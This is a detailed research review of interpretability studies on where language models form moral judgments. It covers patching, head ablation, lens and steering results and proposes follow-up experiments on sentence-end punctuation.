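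Liga and colleagues patched hidden states only at the edited tokens and at the last position, so their evidence about the tokens in between is indirect. It comes from three measurements on the ten attention heads they had selected in each model. Many of these heads are near the depth where attention contributed most across the models, about 40% of the way through the network. In both Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the highest-ranked head is in layer 12 of 32, counting from 0. In the two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, however, the highest-ranked heads are in the first layer.

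### Where signals enter the heads

Liga and colleagues first used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each earlier component affects the score through the query, key and value inputs of the ten heads. They split these estimates by the position where the signal enters. A median of 30 to 40% of the signal entered at the edited tokens, 23 to 28% at the rest of the phrase after the edit, and 21 to 30% at the closing "is" or "is morally".

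Any signal at the words after the edit must have come from the edited tokens through attention heads in earlier layers, so roughly half of the signal that enters the ten heads has already moved between tokens at least once. This result comes closer than any other published result on moral pairs to showing that the model uses information about the edit at later tokens.

The other half may pass through other words on its way from the edited word to the answer. The measurement shows where a signal enters a head, but not where the head sends it. The ten heads operate at every position, so a signal that one of them copies from "Mocking" to "child" enters at "Mocking", just as a signal copied straight to the answer does.

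The share at the closing words is harder to interpret. Without the cue, "is" is the last token of the prompt, so a signal that enters there is already at the answer position. With the cue, the group combines "is", which could be a summary position, with "morally", which is the answer position. The rest of the phrase is also hard to interpret because it includes words like "child" that help describe the act. A signal at "child" could simply represent who was mocked.

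An MLP block was the strongest single source for about 60% of the heads' inputs. MLP blocks work on one position at a time, so one had often processed the information at its position before a head read it. The model could have begun to evaluate the act there, or the first MLP block could equally have encoded which word was edited.

These percentages are more reliable for some models than for others. On 12 earlier pairs, the estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.93 or more in eight models, but only at 0.55 to 0.84 in the other six. When the researchers patched the strongest connections exactly in four of those six, agreement was excellent in Qwen2.5-14B (0.96 to 0.999) but poor in Qwen2.5-3B (0.46 to 0.58), where they say the estimate should not be trusted. In these four models, individual connections into the ten heads moved the score by 0.05 or less on average. This is small next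 to the median behavioural gap on moral pairs, which is 1.00 across all the models, so information about the act seems to reach these heads through many weak connections.

### What the heads attend to

The second measurement is of attention from the answer position. With the cue, the ten heads put a median of 28% of their attention on "is morally" and 4% on the edited tokens, compared with 15% and 2% for the average head. Without the cue, the ten heads put 19% on "is", 9% on the edited tokens and 23% on the rest of the phrase after the edit, compared with 8%, 4% and 8% for the average head. The average head puts over half of its attention on the first token of the prompt, the usual attention sink, while the ten heads put about a quarter of theirs there.

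Part of the 28% is attention from "morally" to itself, and Liga and colleagues don't report how the 28% divides between "is" and "morally", so the figure doesn't show that the model stores a summary at "is". Without the cue, "is" is the last token, and the 19% is entirely its attention to itself, which brings in nothing from elsewhere in the prompt. The heads may also attend to "morally" because the word indicates what kind of answer should follow.

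The 23% on the rest of the phrase is over twice what the edited tokens get. One might expect the reverse if the verdict at the answer position came directly from the edited word. But the rest of the phrase usually has more words. In the playground example, six words follow "Mocking", so an equal split of the 23% would give each less than 4%, compared with 9% for the verb. The published averages cover phrases of several forms and don't report individual words, so they can't show whether the heads concentrate on the end of the phrase.

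### Removing the heads in one place or everywhere

For the third measurement, Liga and colleagues mean-ablated the ten heads at every position except the first token, and then at the last position only. With the cue, ablating them everywhere removed a median of 23% of the behavioural gap on moral pairs, and ablating them at the last position removed 7%. Without the cue, the medians were 18% and about 7%. Ablating random sets of ten heads everywhere removed 1% on average, so the effect depends on which heads are ablated.

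Most of what these heads contribute therefore seems to happen before the answer position. They might copy information about "Mocking" to "child" or "is", where later heads pick it up. They might also help the model connect a verb with its object, which it needs to do with any phrase. The second explanation remains possible because the same ablation removed at least as much of the gap on pairs about other norms (28% with the cue) and about the same on descriptive pairs (25%).

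The difference between 23% and 7% is a rough estimate. The 7% may be too low, because when a head is ablated only at the last position, other heads can still read the same information from earlier tokens and compensate. The effect also varies widely between models. With the cue, ablating the heads at the last position removed 31% of the gap in Llama-3.2-3B, but in six of the 14 models it removed 4% or less, or slightly increased the gap. In Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, replacing almost any ten heads at every position destroyed the gap, so the comparison is not very informative for these two models.

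Liga and colleagues may already have better data. Their main analysis patched each head's output at every position, and as a check they also patched it at the last position only. They report this check only as a ratio between moral and normative pairs. Comparing the size of each head's effect in the two analyses would show how much of its influence comes from its output at earlier positions. Unlike ablation, patching would measure only the part of that output that differs between mocking and comforting.

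### Stored at one token or spread over many

All three measurements fit a model that stores the act at a particular later token. By a third of the way through the layers, the hidden state at "playground" or "is" might contain most of what the model needs, and the answer position would copy it from there. This would be the summarization motif without punctuation, much like the second "movie" in the film reviews. It would explain why the edited tokens stop mattering so early and why so much of the ten heads' effect comes from positions before the last.

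The information could also be spread across several positions. At depth 0.4, "mocking" might still supply some of it, "crying" and "child" some more, and the answer position might already have received a little. No single position would then be sufficient, and patching any one would recover less than half. The weak individual connections into the heads and the roughly even split of incoming signals both fit this explanation somewhat better. So does the sentiment research, where a period shortly before the answer mattered less than a third as much as the words before it.

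In short phrases like these, the information seems more likely to be spread across several tokens than stored in one, but only because no published evidence points to a single token. The measurements group several tokens together, which would hide a single store if there were one. Researchers could test this directly with the existing pairs by patching "a", "crying", "child" and each later token, one at a time and then all together. If patching "playground" or "is" alone recovered most of the gap, that would show the information is stored in one token, but if only the joint patch worked, it would be spread across several.

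Even this test would say nothing about sentence ends, since the main prompts have no punctuation after the act.

### Full sentences with no second version

Liga and colleagues used complete sentences in one follow-up. They took 400 single-sentence scenarios, each 6 to 20 words long, from ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral texts. Half were labelled acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable. In two of the three prompts, the scenario was followed by "This is" or "This is morally". The researchers calculated how much higher the models scored the acceptable scenarios on average, then removed the ten heads.

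| Prompt | Loss when the ten heads are removed | Loss with ten random heads | Models in which the ten heads beat all 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, then "This is morally" | 39% | 1% | 13 of 14 |
| Scenario, then "This is" | 39% | 2% | 10 of 14 |
| Question about good or bad | 37% | 3% | 10 of 14 |

Removing the heads shrank the difference in the models' scores between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios more than it changed the order of the scenarios, so the scores still mostly separated the two groups. In the first prompt, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable scenario scored higher than an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

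The experiment shows that the heads matter for ordinary moral sentences, but it doesn't show what they do at the period. The 39% loss on the scenarios is larger than the 23% loss on moral pairs, perhaps because the heads matter more when a model has to carry a judgment across a period. But the scenarios also differ from the pairs in length, wording and topic, and the 39% comes from comparing two groups of unrelated sentences instead of two versions of the same phrase. Any of these differences could also explain the larger loss.

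Even without a second version of each scenario to patch from, researchers could ablate the sentence ends, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas in film reviews. They would replace the hidden state at each scenario's final period with the average over all 400 scenarios and measure how much the two groups' scores converge. They could do the same at "This", another neutral token that comes after the whole act, for comparison.

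Another of Liga and colleagues' prompts is closer to a patching test. It consists of the question "Is the following good or bad?", a phrase from one of the minimal pairs on its own line, and "Answer: It is". A line break and a colon therefore separate the act from the answer, and both versions of each phrase are available. On a logarithmic version of the score, removing the ten heads reduced the gap on moral pairs by 30%, about the same as in the main prompts with the cue (28%). The researchers patched head outputs but not hidden states in this prompt, so the line break and the colon remain untested.

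### Related studies of moral scenarios

Two queries to a preprint archive on 5 December 2026 turned up no study that patches a moral scenario of several sentences position by position. The search didn't cover theses, forum posts or the wider web, so such a study may well exist.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), the nearest work, uses longer scenarios from ETHICS, Moral Stories and a third benchmark, and has models write out their reasoning in four steps. Its probes identify which ethical theory the reasoning draws on, and work best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B but at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. Because the best layer can differ this much between large models, a test of sentence ends should cover all the layers. The probes compare layers and reasoning steps, but don't show which token in a scenario the model relies on.

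*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes on hidden states by adding directions for moral concepts such as care or fairness. It adds them at the final token, so a change in the answer shows only what that position responds to. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) trains a purpose-built transformer on trolley problems, with one token for each of 23 types of person, such as "Doctor" or "Criminal". Every position has a fixed meaning, which makes the model easy to study, but the input has no sentences, so the model can't be used to study sentence ends.

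### The missing experiment

A prompt that tests the role of punctuation in moral judgment needs two sentences, with the act in the first and the answer after the second. "She mocked a crying child. This is morally" works only without filler between the sentences, because "This" could refer to something in the filler, such as the woman's coat. Replacing "This" with "What she did" avoids the problem, provided that the filler describes things and not actions. In the version with the morally better act, "comforted" replaces "mocked".

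The core of the experiment would follow the comma test by Tigges and colleagues, with attention patterns frozen and value vectors copied from the better version at every layer:

1. Patch the period and keep the values at "mocked a crying child" unchanged.
2. Patch those four words and keep the period unchanged.
3. Patch the words and the period together.
4. Patch the four words and keep every later token before "morally" unchanged.

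The fourth condition matters because the model might gather information at "did" rather than at the period, much as it gathered John's feelings at the second mention of his name. Keeping only the period unchanged would then make no difference, and the result would be the same as for direct reading.

| What the model does | Period patched alone | Words patched, period unchanged | Words patched, all later tokens unchanged |
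|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position reads the act from its words | Little recovery | Nearly full recovery | Nearly full recovery |
| Gathers information mainly at the period | High recovery | Low recovery | Low recovery |
| Gathers it mainly at "did" or another later token | Little recovery | Nearly full recovery | Low recovery |
| Spreads it over many later tokens | Little recovery | Slightly reduced recovery | Low recovery |

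The first row covers both direct reading and late evaluation, which only the single-direction patch described earlier could separate. A mixed result is the most likely outcome, and a simple difference then helps to interpret it:

interaction = R(both) − R(words) − R(period)

R is the recovery from conditions 3, 2 and 1. A clearly negative R would mean that the words and the period duplicate each other, and a clearly positive R would mean that the model needs both. The equivalent figure for the commas in the party stories is 0.

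The filler should come in several lengths, from none to well beyond the 22 tokens used for sentiment. The period's share of the effect may grow with distance, as it did in the sentiment stories, so a weak effect without filler would not be evidence against information gathering at the period. Patching the filler's punctuation and its ordinary words as two further groups would show whether information about the act collects at punctuation or spreads to whichever tokens follow.

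Two controls would make a positive result much more convincing. The first is to add a neutral word before the period ("She mocked a crying child today."), so that the period can be compared with a neighbouring token that isn't punctuation. The second is to copy the period from "She taunted a crying child.", which should leave the answer almost unchanged. If the answer changes much, the patch is disturbing the model in some way unrelated to the verdict. Rewriting the prompts to be about carelessness or bad luck would also show whether any effect is specific to morality.

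*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) provides a small precedent for comparing the influence of intermediate tokens with that of the original words. The researchers trained two-layer models on artificial sequences in which a rationale comes before a claim. They then replaced the hidden states at the rationale in one sequence with those from another and checked which sequence the claim followed. When they did this after the first layer, 73 to 89% of claims followed the new states in models trained to keep rationale and claim consistent, but only 31% did in a model without that training. Whether a model uses its intermediate tokens can evidently depend on how it was trained, which is a reason to test base and instruction-tuned models separately.

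The prompts need careful alignment. In Liga and colleagues' earlier set, 26 or 27 of the 73 moral pairs, depending on the model family, had versions of different token lengths, so patching after the edit mixed up unrelated positions. Information appeared to flow in two different ways, but in all 665 cases the type of flow depended only on whether the worse version was longer. Moral Stories, which gives a moral and an immoral action for each scenario, could supply more natural material, but its actions would need rewriting to equal length.

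Compute is not much of an obstacle to patching every token of the playground prompt at every layer. Liga and colleagues patched all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B for each pair on a single Apple computer, and patching the playground prompt would take less than a third as many runs.

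## What the answer position receives and computes

Any information about the act that the model uses in its answer has to reach the last token by the last layer. The depth at which it arrives, and what later layers do with it, can help show whether the model has already evaluated the act by then or still has to judge a description of it.

### When the difference arrives

When Liga and colleagues patched the last position, recovery first reached one half at a median depth of 0.53 without "morally" and 0.67 with it. Individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.63 without the word and from 0.48 to 0.80 with it.

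The kind of norm made almost no difference to the layer at which pairs reached the halfway mark. Without the cue, moral and normative pairs reached it at the same layer in 11 of the 14 models. With the cue, they did so in seven models and were within one layer of each other in six more. A moral violation such as mocking a child therefore affects the last position at about the same depth as a normative one such as avoiding a party's host, although a separate moral computation could still run in the same layers as the shared one.

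Some of the information probably reaches the last position earlier than these depths suggest. After a patch at that position, all the earlier positions still hold the worse version, and attention heads in later layers can copy information from them. Half recovery therefore means that the last position has received enough information to produce half the effect despite whatever these heads add afterwards.

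### Why "morally" might delay it

The two prompts are identical up to and including "is", so causal masking makes the hidden state at "is" the same in both at every layer. The information that lets the model answer from "is" in the shorter prompt is therefore also present at "is" in the longer one, one token before the answer position. If "morally" gets its information by reading "is", we would expect a delay, and "is" would be a summary position. The medians differ by 0.14, or four to five layers in a 32-layer model, which is enough for an extra step. But the heads at "morally" could also read the act directly, in later layers.

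The delay might arise because an attention head's query depends on the hidden state at its own position, and the model may need several layers to turn "is morally" into a request for a moral verdict. Part of the delay could also come from the score, which is a difference of probabilities. With the cue, the median gap on moral pairs is 1.00 instead of 0.71, so the halfway mark can shift even if the cue doesn't change when the information moves.

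Another of Liga and colleagues' prompts could help show whether the extra token or the request for a moral judgment causes the delay. "Morally speaking, comforting a crying child at the playground is" includes the request but ends in "is". If the depth fell back to about 0.53 for this prompt, the extra token would be the more likely cause. The researchers used the prompt to study features of the hidden state and did not report depths for it. Whatever the cause, the delay is about as long for rude or careless acts as for immoral ones, so it does not suggest that the model deliberates longer about morality.

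### From arrival to answer word

The layers after arrival still do a lot of work. The logit of an answer word w is a sum of contributions from everything that was ever added to the hidden state at the last position:

logit(w) = o(1) · u(w) + o(2) · u(w) + ...

Here o(c) is what component c adds, after the final rescaling, and u(w) is the vector that the model's output step uses for the word w. The formula measures how much each component directly raises the scores of the positive answer words relative to the negative ones.

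Liga and colleagues found that the MLP blocks together contributed a median of 73% of this logit difference with the cue and 74% without it, while all the attention heads contributed 33% and 27%. These figures needn't add up to 100%, because they are medians and a contribution can be negative. The ten heads selected for their effect on moral prompts contributed only 2.2% and 1.4%, so they must influence the answer mainly through later components. In four models, the researchers used exact patching to test the connections they had estimated to be strongest. Those from the last MLP blocks to the output were among the strongest in all four.

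The 73% does not measure how much of the moral evaluation happens in the MLP blocks. A head could bring either "someone mocked a crying child" or "something bad happened" to the last position and have a direct contribution near zero, because its output does not yet favor "wrong" over "right". An MLP block would supply that preference in both cases, but it would also have to evaluate the act in the first case.

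Individual neurons in these blocks respond to many kinds of good and bad conduct. In the late layers, neurons' average changes in activity from the better to the worse version correlate at 0.70 to 0.94 between moral and normative pairs. Liga and colleagues chose the 25 neurons per layer that changed most consistently on half of the normative pairs, then replaced each neuron's activity at the last position with its average. On pairs not used in the selection, this reduced both the moral and the normative gap by up to about a fifth in 10 of the 14 models when the prompt included the cue. Without the cue, it increased the moral gap in several of the larger models, so the judgment doesn't depend on these neurons in any simple way.

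The researchers used a Jacobian lens on the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters to follow the verdict as it takes the form of an answer. The lens estimates which words the model would predict from an intermediate hidden state, using an average linear approximation of the remaining layers. In these estimates, the gap between the two versions reached half its final size at a depth of 0.6 to 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models, and later in the Gemma models. Patching already works at somewhat shallower depths in many models, which suggests that the information reaches the last position before it takes the form of an answer. However, the depth ranges overlap, and a linear lens can miss a verdict that later layers process nonlinearly.

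Interventions on the hidden state support the same conclusion. The researchers reversed its component along the lens direction that separates positive from negative answer words, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth. The direction behaved like the judgment itself only from about three quarters of the depth. In Llama-3.2-1B with the cue, reversing the component there changed the gap on moral pairs by 112% of its size, enough to eliminate it. The effect was much smaller in three of the eight models.

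The last position also receives information that isn't needed for the answer. In the six Llama and Qwen models, the lens can identify which of five standards a phrase involves (morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence) for 77 to 89% of the pairs at the best layer, although the prompt contains no question about the standard. At the output the figure drops to between 31 and 67%, presumably because the position then mainly encodes the answer word. The lens can already separate moral from normative phrases fairly well from a depth of 0.2 to 0.5 onwards. Every word of the phrase can reveal the topic, while the verdict depends on the edited words, so the topic's earlier arrival need not be by design.

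In late layers, typically at a depth of 0.8 to 0.95, the emerging score of the better version often swings towards the negative words before it recovers. With the cue, the worse version's score swings in the same direction, and the difference between the two scores shrinks by at most a third as much as the better version's score. Most of the swing is therefore a shift that affects both versions, so it is not good evidence that the model is reconsidering its verdict on "stealing medicine for a dying child". Liga and colleagues base no conclusion on it.

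### Two tellings of the same event

*Decoded but Unused*, a workshop paper by Konrad and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the last position in longer moral texts. It uses moral dilemmas, each written in sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 400 to 900 characters. The model is asked whether the actions were justified, and the score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

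The pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B barely responded to the framing. In the tuned version, the score shifted by 12.18 logits between the two framings (95% confidence interval 9.48 to 14.82), and the shift went in the expected direction for 83 of the 100 dilemmas. The tuned model tended to condemn, with an average score of about −12 for the condemning versions, −8 for the abstract ones and close to zero for the sympathetic ones. The shift was also positive in every other instruction-tuned model tested, from 3.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen2.5-32B, but the researchers compared only Gemma-3-4B with its pretrained version.

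The versions often differ in more than tone. In the sympathetic version of a scene from *Game of Thrones*, the servant Hodor holds a door shut with his body so that a girl can escape. In the condemning version, the family he serves uses him as a tool and leaves him to die. "These actions" refers to Hodor's actions in the first version and arguably to the family's in the second, so a reader could consistently call the first justified and the second unjustified. Some of the 12.18 may reflect this change in whose actions are being judged rather than a bias towards sympathetic wording.

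Konrad and colleagues ran two checks on the wording. In ten dilemmas that kept length, style and emotional vocabulary the same across versions, the shift was 10.78. In 40 dilemmas with the names replaced, it was 6.19, compared with 8.96 for the originals. In 15 of the 17 dilemmas that shifted the other way, the sympathetic version has a perpetrator recount his own wrongdoing. Leaving out those 15 raised the average shift to 15.22. Something about what the narrator did must therefore reach the model's last position, since the model evidently doesn't just adopt the narrator's attitude.

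Probes at the last token distinguished the sympathetic version from the condemning one with at least 85% accuracy at every layer, both before and after tuning. In the first layers, the last position can hold little more than a mixture of the preceding words, so the probes may only be detecting vocabulary or a first-person narrator. Their accuracy in those layers is weak evidence that the pretrained model represents a moral framing but does not use it.

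### Already there at layer 20

In the tuned model, Konrad and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of 34 (a depth of 0.59) between the condemning and sympathetic versions of a dilemma. They did this for the 83 dilemmas where the two versions' scores differed by at least 2 logits. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the difference, and the reverse recovered 0.521. Patching only the output of layer 20's attention heads recovered 0.135 in either direction, so most of the information must have arrived in earlier layers.

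The patch would succeed equally well whether the model judged the story at the last position or judged it earlier, such as at the story's final period, and passed the result to the last position. To find out where the model judges the story, the researchers would have had to patch earlier positions too.

The two stories don't line up word for word, but both use the same question. If the question follows the story, its words form a common suffix. Patching "Are", "these", "actions" and "justified" one at a time, from the first layer on, would show whether the information passes through the question before it reaches the last token.

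The recovery depends strongly on the direction of the patch. Konrad and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to condemn, since copying in a condemning state reinforces that tendency. Another possible reason is that the last position still attends to the story after layer 20. When a sympathetic state replaces a condemning one, the earlier tokens still describe an atrocity, and later heads can copy that information to the last position again. Blocking attention from the last position to the story after layer 20, much as Mamidanna and colleagues did for sums, would distinguish the two explanations. If the recovery then rose to nearly 1 in both directions, it would mean that the last position already held the information needed for the judgment by layer 20.

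Some attention heads after layer 20 contribute to the shift at the last position. The researchers scored each head by how much its output differs between the two versions along the direction from "No" to "Yes". The highest scores were in layers 23 and 24. Mean-ablating the ten highest-scoring heads at the last token reduced the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits, while ablating ten random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.23 on average. Ablating another ten heads, which worked against the shift, increased it to 14.65.

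These heads could be moving information from the story to the last position, or attending to the last position itself and rewriting what is already there. Konrad and colleagues do not report where the heads attend. Their search would also miss heads that supply a description of the act, or an evaluation in some other form, because such heads would score close to zero on the Yes–No direction. The ten heads are therefore better understood as part of the step that produces the answer than as the place where the model evaluates the story.

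### Turning a framing into "Yes" or "No"

The layers after 20 change the form of the information, and this is the study's most useful finding for locating the verdict. Konrad and colleagues compared two directions at each layer:

ρ(l) = cos(average h(sympathetic) − average h(condemning), u(Yes) − u(No))

The value ρ measures how closely two directions are related. The first is the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at the last token after layer l, and the second is the direction that the output step converts into a preference for "Yes". A value of 0 means the two directions are unrelated. In the pretrained model, ρ never exceeded about 0.05. In the tuned model, it stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 and then fell. At layer 20, the hidden state already determined much of the answer, although the average difference between the versions was almost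 unrelated to "Yes" and "No".

Removing directions from the hidden state shows the same change. The table gives the percentage by which the shift between the two versions shrank.

| What is removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Yes–No direction | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| The four main directions in which the versions differ | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| The same four, without their component along Yes–No | 82% | 82% | 52% |
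| Four random directions (largest effect in 20 attempts) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

The top row is the most informative. At layer 20, removing the Yes–No direction does no more damage than removing the most harmful random set, but by layer 28 most of the effect depends on that direction. The large numbers in the second row are less surprising, because the four directions come from the differences between these same versions. Removing them makes the two hidden states more alike, which necessarily shrinks the shift, whatever the directions represent.

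Late alignment therefore shows that the last position receives information that isn't yet in the form of an answer and converts it over the next few layers, which the patch at layer 20 can't show. It remains unclear whether the model turns a description into a judgment between layers 20 and 25 or turns an existing judgment, such as "this was bad", into the word "No", because both would produce the same rise in ρ.

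The late step seems to have more to do with choosing the word than with evaluating the act. The framing direction aligned much more closely with "Yes" and "No" (0.31) than with "good" and "bad" (0.09) or "justified" and "unjustified" (0.07), even though the question was whether the actions were justified. The last figure is barely above the 0.05 for "north" and "south". Konrad and colleagues conclude that the information ends up in a general code for evaluation, because the average for nine evaluative word pairs was four times the average for five neutral ones. But much of the evaluative average comes from the two versions of yes and no.

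A better test would use a question with the opposite polarity, such as "Were these actions wrong?", which calls for "Yes" where the original question calls for "No". A researcher could take the direction that separates the two framings at layer 20 under the original question and add it to the hidden state under the reversed one. The answer should move towards "No" if the direction means "this was acceptable", and towards "Yes" if it already means "answer yes". Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea to separate harmfulness from refusal. Repeating the test at layer 25 would show whether the meaning changes between the two layers.

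Liga and colleagues also removed the evaluative words, by showing models both versions of a pair as options A and B and ending the prompt with "I choose Option". The models picked the better version in a median of 90% of pairs. Removing the ten selected heads reduced this preference by 24% on moral pairs, compared with 5% for random heads. The reduction was 7% when the question was only which option contained a certain word. So the heads do more than prepare words like "wrong", at least in some models. Removing them had a larger effect than removing any random set in only six of the 14 models.

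Liga and colleagues' pretrained models show clear moral preferences when completing "is morally", so a route from the act to an evaluative word exists before tuning. This supports the earlier suspicion that the pretrained Gemma failed only at the yes-or-no format. On the new moral pairs, the effect's distribution over attention heads is similar in the pretrained and tuned versions of the seven models they compared, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 in six models and 0.78 in the seventh.

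### Steering the last position

Researchers can also change a verdict by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state at the last token. Liga and colleagues calculated this direction as the average difference between better and worse versions on half of the moral and normative pairs, then added it on the other half. Adding one step of it at three quarters of the depth raised the score of both versions by 40 to 240% of the pair's gap in all 14 models. The same direction also worked on descriptive pairs, such as one about the harvest after a drought.

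A position can respond to steering even if the verdict normally forms elsewhere. The researchers chose the last token in advance, and later layers would turn steering towards "good" into a positive word no matter where the model had made its judgment. The same applies to the earlier *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* by Liga and Yu (2025), which selected the MLP neurons whose activity at the last token differed most between the two versions of a moral pair and used them to steer the judgment.

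The content of the direction is more informative than its effect. When Liga and colleagues calculated it separately for moral and normative pairs, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 at three quarters of the model's depth. An act of cruelty and a breach of etiquette have little in common as descriptions, so the last position must hold something close to a shared evaluation by then. But the answer direction takes over at roughly the same depth, so the shared part could be the beginning of a word like "good" or "wrong". The evidence that an evaluation is already formed when it reaches the last position would be much stronger if the two directions were similar at about half the depth and unrelated to the answer words there.

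A topic direction, the average difference between moral and normative phrases, has a different effect. Adding it made all 14 models more likely to say that a phrase was "a matter of" morality or ethics. When the prompt left out this cue and invited a judgment instead, the same kind of direction lowered the score for every type of pair. The last position so holds both the topic and how good or bad it is, but adding a topic direction also affects the judgment.

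### When the model writes its reasons first

All of these experiments take the verdict from a single prediction. Many current models write out their reasons between the scenario and the answer. Causal masking works as before, but the model's own words become part of its input. Once it has written that mocking the child was cruel, the final position can copy that evaluation, much as a model copies sentiment from "horrible" in a film review. The verdict on the act would then have formed at the position that predicted "cruel" or earlier, and examining the last layers at the final answer would reveal little about it.

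The written reasons may not determine the answer, though. In the artificial sequences described earlier, how much they affected the answer depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Huang and colleagues' probes of written moral reasoning don't show whether the final verdict depends on the reasons or on the scenario.

A researcher could start by taking the reasons a model wrote about mocking a child, placing them after the story about comforting one, and checking whether the answer follows the reasons or the story. The mismatch might confuse the model, so the reasons should avoid naming the act ("What matters here is how the child felt"). The same neutral reasons could then follow both versions of the story, and any difference in the verdict would have to come from the scenario, either directly or through the hidden states at the words of the reasons. Patching those hidden states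 while leaving the scenario unchanged would show how much of the difference passes through them.
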